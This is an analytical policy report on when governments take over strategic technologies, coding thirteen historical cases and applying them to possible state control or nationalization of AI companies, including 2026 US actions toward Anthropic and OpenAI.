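Private customers pay AI companies far more than the armed forces do. If OpenAI's 100 million paying users spend an average of $10 a month, which is an assumption, they bring in $12 billion a year. Anthropic's main Pentagon agreement equaled only about 2 percent of its annualized revenue at the end of 2025. The military's share of semiconductor sales was about five times that in 1979, when the Defense Department was already struggling to get the chips it wanted.

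AI's market was much smaller at first. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, while investors still covered most of its costs. But businesses were already buying large quantities of translation, writing and customer support, which such models could replace. AI therefore scores yes, although a stricter coder might date the market from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

Takeover would put much of this market at risk. The United States has about 340 million people, so if each person has one account, more than two-thirds of ChatGPT's weekly users must live elsewhere. Many foreign companies would hesitate to send their documents to a model owned by the US government, and some would move to Chinese or open-weight models. The company would then earn much less revenue than it did before the takeover.

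#### Which kind of market is it?

AI is closer to integrated circuits than to the telegraph because customers can choose between suppliers. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compares ChatGPT's growth with that of Gemini, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all from different companies. A chatbot can answer a question equally well whether or not the user's friends use the same one, whereas a telegraph was useless without an office near the recipient. Many businesses can also run an open-weight model on their own or rented computers.

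ChatGPT's size alone does not make OpenAI a network monopoly. In 1964 two companies had half of the integrated circuit market, but buyers could still buy from others. OpenAI has growing influence over how people find information. A company manager said that searches and similar requests on ChatGPT had reached about 20 percent of Google's volume (ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026)). By that figure, Google still handles about five times as many, and it also makes leading AI models.

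The competition could weaken in two ways. The high cost of computing could drive out all but one or two developers, leaving customers with the kind of joint pricing that angered the telegraph's users in 1865. Customers could also become tied to one company. An AI agent that has years of a person's messages and access to their bank account is harder to replace than a chatbot, and a business may have to rebuild and retest its software before changing models. If a company's agents also worked best with one another, AI would begin to have real network effects.

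In that situation, AI's many users would protect its owners less. Users who could not easily leave would have reason to press the government for lower prices or guaranteed access. The American record with telegraphs and telephones suggests that they would probably get regulation before public ownership.

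## Which variables separate takeover from release

Each of the six variables explains some of the histories but not others. Telegrams had plenty of civilian customers, and the British state took over the business anyway. Public-key cryptography needed secrecy, but the American government never gained control of it. Counting across many cases can show whether a variable makes a difference overall. Two studies have done this with longer lists of inventions, but both measured who developed a technology, not whether a state later took it over.

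### Two published datasets

In September 2024 a research fellow who posts as Luise published *Will the US Government Control the First AGI?* on the Effective Altruism Forum. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical AI system about as capable as a person across most kinds of mental work. The study uses a list of innovations from 1886 to 2023 that Bill Anderson-Samways had compiled in unpublished research. The list includes general-purpose technologies, dual-use technologies, and ambitious goals that a serious scientific field had set out to reach. It has 27.5 entries, apparently because one counts as a half.

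The US government counts as in control if it could make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment just before the technology first succeeded. The first synthetic virus scores 1, and the laser and the automobile score 0. The electronic computer scores 0.33 because several groups developed it under different arrangements. The scores add up to 7.7, or 28 percent of the list.

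Luise found that the government controlled 35 percent of the innovations from the world wars and the Cold War, compared with 19 percent of those from other years. It also controlled 38 percent of the costly innovations, compared with 24 percent of the rest. An innovation counts as costly if its developer spent a share of GDP that would equal at least $1 billion today. The rate of government control did not clearly decline over time.

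Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney wrote the second study, *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, in 2025. They coded 35 innovations, all from the United States, by the same strict definition of a government-led project that they used for their forecasts, and sorted them into five reference classes:

| Reference class | How the researchers chose the cases | Government-led |
|---|---|---|
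| Past AI developments | Much-cited models that the research group Epoch AI considers historically significant | 23% |
| General-purpose technologies | A list in a 2005 book on long-term economic growth | 40% |
| Dual-use technologies | A list in a 2014 review of Canadian research policy | 57% |
| Ambitious science and engineering | A 2021 list of feasible technologies that a serious field was trying to build | 63% |
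| Megaprojects | Projects that cost more than 0.1 percent of GDP | 78% |

The researchers also built a tool that combined the classes. Weighting all five equally gave an estimate of 59 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 21 to 88 percent.

#### Why the figures differ

These two studies can yield base rates from 19 to 78 percent, depending on which figure is quoted. Much of the spread comes from the choice of cases. A list of the country's most expensive projects is bound to include many that only a government would order, while most highly cited AI models come from universities and companies.

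Foreign inventions also lower the 2024 figure. Luise's list includes the automobile, which German inventors developed and the US government had no chance to control. The 2025 study leaves such cases out. If a quarter of the 2024 list were foreign inventions that the US government did not control, dropping them would raise the rate from 28 to 37 percent.

The two studies also define high cost differently. The 2025 study's cutoff for a megaproject, equivalent to about $30 billion today, is roughly thirty times the 2024 study's cutoff for a costly innovation. The 38 percent and 78 percent figures therefore apply to projects of quite different sizes.

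The studies classify people differently even where they cover similar ground. Luise estimates that contractors completed only 22 percent of the innovations under government control, while *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes consortia and private contracts as the most common forms of government-led project. Luise counted everyone on the Manhattan Project as working for the government, whatever their usual employer.

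The five classes are small and overlap. The smallest class sizes that could produce those five percentages add up to 42 innovations, but the list has only 35, so some innovations must belong to more than one class. If the megaproject class has just nine members, a different decision about one of them would move its share by 11 percentage points.

Neither study confirms the other, because Anderson-Samways supplied the labels for the first and co-wrote the second. The classes also overlap heavily with the categories in his earlier work. Any mistake in his judgment could therefore appear in both studies.

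According to one of the forecasters who saw the data, none of the 35 innovations in the 2025 study involved nationalizing a private project midway. When the US government led one of these projects, it nearly always did so by agreement or with its own staff. A base rate from either study therefore measures how often states led development, not how often they took over private projects.

### Objections to the labels

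One commenter on the forum thought the 2024 labels looked unreliable. The airplane scores 0, although Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman all worked for the government during the Second World War. The decoding of the human genome also scores 0, although the US government started and directed the Human Genome Project and paid for most of it. The entries vary greatly in breadth, from "nanotechnology" to a single technique for letting a virus infect new hosts. The list includes the Standard Model of particle physics but not relativity or quantum mechanics.

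Luise agreed that the labels were imperfect but thought they were reasonable approximations on average. The airplane scores 0 because the Wright brothers had no government affiliation when they invented it. The list has gaps mostly because time was short. The study mentions two more gaps, the gene-editing method CRISPR and the F-35 fighter.

The commenter replied that by the same reasoning AI could never count as government-controlled, since McCulloch, Pitts and Rosenblatt had invented neural networks with little government involvement. The example is poor, because the US Navy's research office paid for Rosenblatt's work, but the objection is sound. A label based on the inventor is a poor guide to who controls the industry forty years later. Luise answered that nobody knows which step in developing AGI will be crucial, so mixing early and late stages is reasonable. Ideally, a researcher would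 score control separately at each stage.

The disputed labels matter more than this exchange suggests. Changing the airplane and the human genome from 0 to 1 would raise the overall rate from 28 to 35 percent. If they keep their dates of 1903 and the early 2000s, both fall in Luise's peacetime years, and the peacetime rate would rise from 19 to 36 percent. That would be slightly higher than the rate for war and cold war, so the gap between them would disappear.

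### Could the gaps be chance?

Even if every label is right, a gap between two small groups may be due to chance. Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as unlikely as the one observed. The test works only with whole numbers, so Luise's fractions have to be rounded.

For cost, rounding gives 3 government-controlled innovations out of 8 costly ones, and 5 out of 20 others. That makes 28 innovations in all, of which 8 are controlled. Suppose cost made no difference, so that the 8 controlled innovations were a random draw from the 28. The probability that exactly *x* of them would be costly is

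*P(x)* = C(8, *x*) × C(20, 8 − *x*) / C(28, 8),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. This gives the following chances:

| Costly innovations among the controlled | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 (observed) | 28% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 5 or more | 2% |

The test adds up the probabilities of every result that is no more likely than the observed one. Only a result of 2 is more likely than 3, so the total, called the p-value, is about 0.65. If cost had no effect, a result at least this unusual would occur about two times in three. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they take a gap seriously.

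War is no better at separating takeover from release. The rounded counts are 5 out of 16 innovations from war and cold war, and 2 out of 12 from peacetime. If war made no difference, the chance of exactly 5 would be 24 percent, and only a result of 4, at 34 percent, would be more likely, so the p-value is about 0.66.

Cost and war may still matter, because a list this short would usually miss a real effect. A researcher would need roughly 170 innovations in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap as large as the one for cost, and about 120 in each group for the war gap. Modern history probably doesn't contain that many comparable technologies.

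The two gaps may also partly overlap. Luise notes that governments do much of their most expensive research because of war or rivalry. The division between war and peace also separates the years from 1914 to the end of the Cold War from all other years, and these differed in many ways besides the fighting.

### The thirteen cases coded

The thirteen cases distinguish who built a technology from who ended up with it, though they cannot make up for the weakness of the longer lists. The table below applies the coding rules to each case, with the two measures of state control in the last columns.

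| Case | State origin | Military salience | Wartime birth | Capital intensity | Need for secrecy | Civilian market | Control at peak | Control after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Internet backbone | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Military aircraft | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| US radio | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
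| British jet engine | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| US synthetic rubber | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Communications satellites | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Nuclear fission | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Private gas centrifuges | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Public-key cryptography | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
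| Integrated circuits | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| British telegraph | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |

The state controlled eight of the thirteen technologies at some point, and still controlled five of them after ten years. Three of the eight came out of state-led projects. The state took over the other five: radio, the jet engine, synthetic rubber, gas centrifuges and the telegraph. Congress also closed nuclear fission to private firms in 1946, but no private owner had a reactor, so fission is not counted as a takeover.

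Several answers are close calls:

- Military salience: the jet engine scores yes because the Royal Air Force was paying Frank Whittle's salary while he built it, though the ministry's first contract came eleven months after the first run. Integrated circuits score yes because the armed services were already paying for other ways to shrink electronics. Synthetic rubber scores no because companies were selling it to industrial customers in the 1930s, before the military pressed for large quantities. Centrifuges score no because the Atomic Energy Commission, though it made nuclear weapons, was a civilian agency.
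- State origin: communications satellites count as private because AT&T built Telstar. The Defense Department had launched a simpler satellite, SCORE, in 1958, and starting from that one would change the answer. Public-key cryptography counts as private because the American researchers knew nothing of the earlier British government work.
- Secrecy: GPS scores no because its planners always intended to publish one signal and protected the other with encryption, so the basic design did not need to be secret.
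- Capital intensity: the telegraph scores no because the first British line ran for little more than a mile beside a London railway, and nobody had yet estimated the cost of a national network.
- Civilian market: GPS scores no because companies could sell receivers but nobody was selling a navigation signal. Centrifuges score no because the market for reactor fuel was still mostly a prospect.

The answers on outcomes are also debatable. Radio is marked "no" at ten years because RCA was a private company by then. The conference paper *Can (Should) States Control Technologies?* reports that RCA's official sponsors expected the company to behave as if it were under state control. But RCA came to control the patents that made broadcasting profitable and soon stopped behaving that way, so "no" seems right.

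### Which variables make a difference

For each feature, the next table compares cases that have it with cases that lack it. The takeover columns cover only the ten technologies that began in private hands, since a state can't take over a technology it already has. The last two columns cover all thirteen.

| Variable | Takeovers with it | Takeovers without it | State control after ten years with it | State control after ten years without it |
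|---|---|---|---|---|
| State origin | not applicable | 5 of 10 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 10 |
| Military salience | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 5 |
| Wartime birth | no cases | 5 of 10 | 1 of 1 | 4 of 12 |
| Capital intensity | 1 of 1 | 4 of 9 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 10 |
| Need for secrecy | 2 of 3 | 3 of 7 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 9 |
| Civilian market | 3 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 6 |

The first variable is capital intensity. The state kept all three expensive technologies for at least ten years, but only two of the ten cheaper ones. If those five had been drawn at random from the thirteen, the chance of including all three expensive ones would be 10 in 286 (p = 0.035).

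This result is weaker than it looks, partly because the table contains about a dozen comparisons. A dozen independent tests, each with a 3.5 percent chance of a false alarm, would produce at least one about a third of the time. The state also led two of the three expensive technologies, GPS and fission, from the start, so it may have kept them because it already had them. Private companies originated only the third, synthetic rubber.

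The ranking also depends on how a coder reads "full use". If the cost of the telegraph includes the later national network, the state kept all four expensive technologies and one of the nine others, and the p-value falls to 0.007. But a coder who does that for the telegraph should do the same for aircraft, jet engines and integrated circuits, which also grew into very expensive industries. The state would then have kept four of seven expensive technologies and one of the six others, and the p-value would rise to 0.27.

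The second variable is state origin. After ten years, the government controlled two of the three technologies that began in its hands and three of the ten that began in private hands. We would expect this difference from inertia alone, but if the Defense Department had given up GPS, the two rates would be almost the same.

The third variable is the need for secrecy. Technologies that needed it were somewhat more likely to come under state control and stay there, but most of the difference would disappear if one case had gone the other way.

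The state took over half of the technologies with a civilian market and half of those without, so having a market made no difference to whether takeover occurred. State control was less likely to last where there was a market, lasting in two of seven cases compared with three of six where there was none. The two lasting cases with a market were synthetic rubber and the telegraph, and both had customers who needed the product and no competitive private supplier at the time.

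Military salience comes last because its relationship with state control is the opposite of what we would expect. After ten years, the state still controlled only two of the eight militarily salient technologies, compared with three of the five others. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29), so it doesn't show that military interest protects a company. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that states end up owning whatever their armed forces want.

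Wartime birth can't be ranked against the other variables because fission is the only one of the thirteen technologies that first worked during a war for which the government had mobilized the economy.

### Does war lead to takeover, and secrecy to lasting control?

The histories suggest that war leads states to take control of technologies, as with radio, and that secrecy leads them to keep that control, as with nuclear fission.

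Whether a technology was in private hands when a war came is a more useful test of the first half than whether it originated during a war. Four of the thirteen technologies were in private hands when a war came: aircraft, radio, the jet engine and synthetic rubber. The state took over three of them. The six other private technologies did not go through a mobilized war in private hands, and the state took over two of them, the telegraph and centrifuges. The difference is in the expected direction, but the p-value is 0.52.

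Synthetic rubber may not belong in the wartime group, because the US government agreed to own the plants in May 1941, seven months before the country entered the war. If rubber is moved, the wartime group has two takeovers out of three and the other group has three out of seven, which is no evidence that war predicts takeover. Aircraft are the clearest exception to the war half of the idea.

State control seems to last longer when the takeover happens in peacetime. Radio and the jet engine went back to private companies, or stayed with them, within ten years of their wartime takeovers. Synthetic rubber did too, but it took longer. The state kept the telegraph and the centrifuge field, which it took over in peacetime. A government that acts in peacetime needs a reason that doesn't depend on a war, so that reason is less likely to go away.

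Two American cases outside the thirteen fit this pattern. Wilson nationalized the railroads in December 1917, as Bunk notes, and the government returned them in 1920. It held the telephone system for only a year. Bunk also mentions the gunmaker Smith & Wesson and hundreds of companies during and after the Second World War. This list of takeovers is fair evidence that wartime ones were usually temporary, but it can't show how often war leads to a takeover.

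The secrecy half of the idea predicts less well. Of the eight technologies that the state controlled at some point, three needed secrecy, and the state kept two of them (fission and centrifuges). Private companies were building the third, the jet engine, ten years after the takeover. The state also kept three of the five technologies that did not need secrecy (GPS, synthetic rubber and the telegraph). If GPS counts as needing secrecy, the state kept three of the four that needed it and two of the four that did not, and the p-value is still 1.0.

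Secrecy may matter only when the state can enforce it, as it could for reactors and centrifuges but not for jet engines or public-key cryptography. With this qualification, secrecy fits all four cases, but the qualification was chosen to fit them, so they are not evidence for it.

The readiness of private companies to take over the work fits the outcomes of the eight controlled technologies better than secrecy does. Companies were ready in all three cases where the state gave up control: commercial carriers for the Internet, General Electric for radio, and Rolls-Royce and others for jet engines. No company was in a position to replace GPS. The government sold the rubber plants and licensed private reactors only once companies wanted them. The telegraph and centrifuges are exceptions, because private companies wanted those businesses and the state shut them out. This explanation also came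 after the fact and needs testing on other technologies, but none of the six variables measures whether companies were ready.

### Why thirteen cases cannot settle it

Six yes-or-no variables can combine in 64 ways. The thirteen cases cover only nine of these combinations, so 55 have no historical example. AI, which has one of those 55 combinations, is private, militarily salient and expensive, began in peacetime with no need for secrecy, and has a large civilian market.

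The combinations that repeat are a bigger problem because their outcomes differ. Centrifuges and public-key cryptography have identical scores on all six variables, but the American government closed the centrifuge field and failed to control cryptography. The British telegraph and recombinant DNA also have identical scores, but the state bought the telegraph and left recombinant DNA alone. Radio, communications satellites and integrated circuits share a third set of scores, but only radio came under state control. A rule based only on these six variables must give the same prediction for cases with the same scores, so it will be wrong about at least three of the thirteen cases at the peak and at least two after ten years.

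At least four variables are missing: whether the state can enforce secrecy, whether the market is a network monopoly, whether a war comes while the technology is in private hands, and national politics. Adding them would remove the contradictions, but ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 possible combinations and could fit almost any set of thirteen outcomes.

The variables are also correlated. Fission scores yes on five of the six, so it supports state origin, war, cost and secrecy together, and counting cases cannot show which of them mattered. Without fission, the only evidence that expensive technologies stay with the state is GPS and synthetic rubber, and secret technologies were still with the state after ten years no more often than the others (one of three against three of nine).

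Some variables may work only in combination. Johansen and Kruck (2025) argue in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* that governments want both to control private experts and to have them be as capable as possible, but that more of one means less of the other. When technology is changing quickly, officials need the experts too much to restrict them, so they settle for voluntary guidelines. Strong rivalry with another country pushes officials to build up the state's own capacity instead. When both pressures are strong, they impose strict rules on private companies.

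In this theory, the effect of rivalry depends on how fast the technology is changing, which comparing one variable at a time would miss. Neither rivalry nor the pace of technological change is among the six variables. Johansen and Kruck also find that the US government's approach to autonomous weapons changed several times over a few decades, so a single yes or no may be accurate only for the year in which someone checked. But their evidence covers only one country and one kind of weapon, which is too narrow to show that their two variables would do better on the thirteen cases.

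The choice of cases also distorts the rates. The state took over half of the ten private technologies in the table, while the 2025 list of 35 innovations apparently contains no nationalizations. The table and the list use different definitions, but the main reason for the gap is that Power Jets, the telegraph and the centrifuge companies are among the thirteen cases because the state took them over. Cases chosen to include both outcomes can help explain why the outcomes differ, but they cannot show how common either one is, so the 50 percent is not a base rate. Even if the ten were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 24 to 76 percent.

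Finally, whoever codes a famous case already knows how it ended, and the table has enough close calls that this could affect the results. Changing two of the 78 answers, so that the telegraph and centrifuges count as capital-intensive, would make cost a perfect predictor of lasting control, with states keeping control of all five expensive technologies and none of the other eight. A coder who believed cost was important could make both changes in good faith.

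Publishing the rules for choosing and coding cases makes this kind of bias easier to catch, because other researchers can apply the same rules and see where they disagree. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023), a study of how dual-use technology affects cooperation between states, has an online appendix that explains how its technologies were chosen and includes a code book and the dataset. Having two people code the thirteen cases separately would be an easy improvement. Hiding the outcomes from them would be much harder, because anyone who knows enough about the first reactor to code it also knows who kept it.

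## What the comparison implies for AI companies

The thirteen cases show which past situations AI resembles, but they can't give a reliable probability that a government will take over an AI company. The table below lists the answers for AI under the coding rules. The last column shows how a coder would answer in December 2026, when only the answer on secrecy would be different.

| Variable | AI at birth (around 2020) | AI in December 2026 |
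|---|---|---|
| State origin | No | No |
| Military salience | Yes, narrowly | Yes |
| Wartime birth | No | No |
| Capital intensity | Yes, though a strict coder could say no | Yes |
| Need for secrecy | No | Yes |
| Civilian market | Yes | Yes |

When they were new, four of the thirteen technologies differed from AI on only one variable. US radio, communications satellites and integrated circuits were much cheaper than AI, and the armed forces were not yet asking for synthetic rubber. The state took over radio and rubber, left integrated circuits to their makers, and gave international satellite service to a chartered private company. Ten years later, rubber was the only one of the four that the state still controlled. Nuclear fission, which is often compared to AI, differed from it on four variables.

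The cases were chosen to include takeovers, and this count gives all six variables equal weight, so two takeovers in four cases do not justify a forecast of 50 percent. The circumstances of each case are a better guide. The American government took over radio when it went to war, and it paid for the rubber plants because no company would. Neither reason applied to integrated circuits, which several competing companies were eager to make. AI in late 2026 also has willing investors and competing suppliers, and the American economy is not mobilized for war. As long as that continues, AI companies should expect the government to buy from them and restrict their sales, but not to take them over.

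### If war breaks out

A war would make state takeover of AI more likely, even though it would not change any of AI's scores, since AI already exists in private hands. The thirteen cases support this prediction only weakly. Of the four cases closest to AI, the state took over only radio and rubber, the two that went through a mobilized war in private hands. But the state had agreed to own the rubber plants before the United States entered the war.

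State control would probably not last, since most of the wartime takeovers were temporary.

In a war with China, US officials would probably want computing power and the models best at cyber operations. They could get much of this by putting defense orders ahead of commercial ones, which the Defense Production Act already allows. A company that refused to cooperate would be more likely to be taken over, though officials would still need a new law to seize it.

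### If secrecy becomes decisive

Changing AI's secrecy score to "yes" makes little difference to the count. The British jet engine joins the four nearest cases, and all five now differ from AI on two variables. The state took over three of the five and still controlled one after ten years.

The factor count is a poor guide for AI because it ignores whether secrecy is possible. Private gas centrifuges and public-key cryptography score the same, but the American government could impose secrecy only on centrifuge research. AI resembles centrifuges in that a handful of American companies build the strongest models, so officials know whom to restrain. But as with cryptography, their control is limited, because they cannot restrain Chinese developers or the use of open-weight models.

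A decision to keep the strongest models off the public market would change the comparison much more. Strict secrecy might require this, because public access lets others train their own models on a model's outputs, a technique called distillation. AI would then lose its civilian market, and the jet engine would become the closest historical comparison, differing only in cost. Power Jets depended on the British government for its orders and its factory, so its directors had little choice but to sell. An AI developer that could sell only to the Pentagon would be in much the same position. It would also be cheaper to buy, because its value depends on sales to the public.

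A state takeover to protect secrets could also last longer than a wartime takeover. The reason for wartime control ends with an armistice, but a dangerous design has to be kept secret until others have it too.

### What forecasters expected in 2025

The forecasts in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* are probably the most careful attempt to quantify these possibilities. The organizers invited 26 people to a three-hour online workshop, and six forecasters and five policy experts took part. Between them, the experts had experience at the Defense Department, the CIA, a national laboratory and two AI companies.

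On average, the policy experts gave a 40 percent chance that a government-led project would build and acquire the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold, and the forecasters gave 28 percent. The overall average was 34 percent, including only 4 percentage points for nationalization midway and 3 for legal compulsion.

Each participant gave a 90 percent interval for the probability that they thought a perfectly rational forecaster with all available information would assign. The average interval ran from 11 to 61 percent, and its width reflects participants' doubts about their own forecasts, not disagreement among them. Discussion did little to reduce the doubts or the disagreement. Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates after seeing the historical data, but mostly by small amounts, and their first estimates closely predicted their final ones (R² = 0.9).

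Three participants thought national security could push the government into a project, especially if China seemed close to matching or passing the United States. Four thought the government would rather support private companies, because it favors free markets or lacks its own experts. Four participants also thought the system might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government could organize a project.

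These arguments also explain why participants preferred some forms of project to others. Four thought officials would not want to pick a winner among the companies, which favors a consortium (14 percent). One added that a consortium might need only coordination, so Congress would not have to approve vast spending. Four argued against a government laboratory because such laboratories are far behind industry in computing power and especially talent.

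Three participants thought the political climate was against nationalization, and one warned that employees might resign in protest. Five thought legal compulsion would become more likely if a military adversary developed very advanced AI, because compulsion would be a quick way to respond. One participant thought a sudden disaster could also make nationalization more likely, though another doubted that the government would be caught by surprise.

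The 4 percent figure covers only a transfer from a private laboratory to a government one during the project that produces this particular system, not the chance that the United States will ever nationalize an AI company. If the government took over a company before that project began, the laboratory would count as a government one. If it waited until the system was finished, the takeover would not count, although two participants thought nationalization was more likely then. The chance of a takeover at some point is therefore probably higher than 7 percent, but participants were not asked to estimate it.

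Its private contractor category (9 percent) also includes companies that sign under pressure, unless the government uses a legal instrument to compel them. Agreement and coercion were just as hard to tell apart in Nazi Germany.

Participants gave a 46 percent chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control a government-led project, if there is one. Combined with the main forecast, that gives about a 16 percent chance of a military or intelligence project. One participant noted that military control might exclude foreign nationals, a serious problem for laboratories that employ many of them.

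### What governments have done by December 2026

Nothing the U.S. government has done so far is a takeover as this report defines it, but several of its actions are stronger than anything it had done to an AI company before 2026.

#### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic allowed national security agencies to use its Claude models but prohibited their use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives a timeline based on the court's opinion. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" by February 27. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk, and on March 6 the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

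Officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act against the company. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because compelling the company made sense only if the military needed Claude, while the designation implied that Claude was too risky to keep using. Using the Act could have been a takeover if it had let officials decide how Anthropic trained its models. An order that only put defense work ahead of other customers would have been closer to regulation.

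The designation is a procurement decision that bars the military from using Claude and restricts contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. Anthropic still decides what to build and can sell it to everyone else, so the designation gives the government less control than a contract would. It may have a greater effect on other companies, which have now seen what can happen to a supplier that rejects the government's terms.

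Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate designations. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by 2–1. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). He noted that in three major cases since 2018, the full court had reversed rulings that had favored the executive.

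#### Review before release

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The announcement caused alarm in Washington, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). President Trump's order of June 2 told officials to design a secret test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary review system in which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) emphasizes that the order created no licensing requirement and gave the government no veto. The Commerce Department's testing center already had voluntary agreements with major developers, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expected the new system to build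 on them.

The government soon went beyond voluntary review, which is weaker than regulation. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department issued the export-control directive that led Anthropic to disable two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Officials were concerned about a possible way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

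The department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

This was still regulation, and it lasted only 18 days. But it took a finished product off the market overnight and gave officials strong leverage in negotiating its safeguards. If they did the same with every major model, they would have much of the control over development and use that defines a takeover, without owning any shares.

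#### Equity stakes

By June 2026 Trump had proposed taking direct stakes in AI companies, but the White House had not explained how large the stakes would be or how it would use them. Lutnick reportedly favored putting the shares in a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use them to finance "Trump Accounts," the government's investment accounts for children (Fortune (2026)).

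OpenAI then reportedly discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). The stake would have been worth $25 billion at OpenAI's October 2025 valuation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that other leading AI companies do the same, according to Moon (2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Zuckerman (2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*) suggests that the companies may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. In the autumn, Trump was still saying that the United States might take the stakes.

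A 5 percent stake would not be a takeover under the definition used here, but critics think such definitions give too much weight to the percentage. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, argues in an essay that even a minority stake becomes a powerful means of control when politicians use it. In 2015 the French government temporarily raised its stake in the carmaker Renault from 15 to almost 20 percent to block a resolution on voting rights that the company's board supported.

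The Renault case shows that a small stake can decide an important vote, especially when the law gives the state extra voting rights. It does not show that the French government decided what cars Renault would build. For AI companies, the rights attached to the government's shares will matter more than the number of shares. A passive stake like the one in Intel would bring the government money, but it would need a right such as a veto to control which models a company releases.

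#### China

China's government has more control over its AI companies than the U.S. government has, although private owners founded most of the leading Chinese ones. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering most chatbots to the Chinese public, whereas this kind of review is voluntary in the United States. The Chinese state also takes small stakes that carry special rights. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which now makes the Doubao chatbot, and got a seat on the subsidiary's board. The U.S. government did not get a board seat with its much larger stake in Intel.

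These measures are formally regulation and a minority stake, but Chinese companies are much less able to resist an official request, a difference Kot calls state-business relations. The thirteen cases are all American or British, so they offer little guidance on what Beijing will do next.

### Positions on nationalization

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a government project in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, as quoted in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. He bases this prediction on military importance and the need for secrecy, arguing that superintelligence will decide the balance of military power and that private companies cannot protect its secrets from China.

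Military salience was a poor predictor of lasting state control in the thirteen cases, and secrecy seemed to help only when the state could enforce it. But Aschenbrenner's forecast does not depend on nationalization. He thinks the project could be a joint venture between the government and companies, much like the Pentagon's relationship with its defense contractors. In this report's terms, that would be a state-led project. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a government project only a 13 percent chance of developing "transformative AI" when the workshop's organizers checked in 2025.

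*Soft Nationalization*, by Cheng and Katzke, agrees that national security will drive the government's actions, but predicts that officials will add controls as their concerns grow and take full ownership only as a last resort. This view depends on capital intensity and the civilian market as well as military salience, because the companies are very expensive and their models are closely tied to large commercial businesses. The main objection is that these obstacles are large only in ordinary times. A government that believed superintelligence was close and threatened the country's survival might find the money and pass the necessary laws.

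Events so far fit Cheng and Katzke's theory better than Aschenbrenner's. In 2026 the government used procurement rules and export controls and talked about equity, while the companies stayed private. But Cheng and Katzke's theory is also easier to confirm, because almost any new rule can count as a step toward soft nationalization. A better test is whether the controls accumulate. The government lifted the June export controls within weeks, though Anthropic's security commitments may last longer.

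Adam Thierer is mainly concerned with what governments should do. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, he opposes full ownership, equity stakes and profit-sharing "partnerships". He argues that competition finds good ideas officials could not have picked in advance, and that some of today's leading AI firms were unknown a few years ago. He also argues that companies partnered with the state would put more effort into pleasing politicians. He fears that officials would use their shares to influence what models tell people, and for that reason considers state ownership of AI more dangerous than state ownership of a steelmaker.

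Thierer relies most on the civilian market and on the rapid pace of change, a factor not among the six variables. The British telegraph supports his argument because the Post Office ran large deficits and held back the telephone. GPS is a good counterexample because many private businesses depend on a signal the military controls. But GPS needed one reliable network, while AI developers compete to improve their models, so Thierer's argument is stronger for AI than for strategic technology in general.

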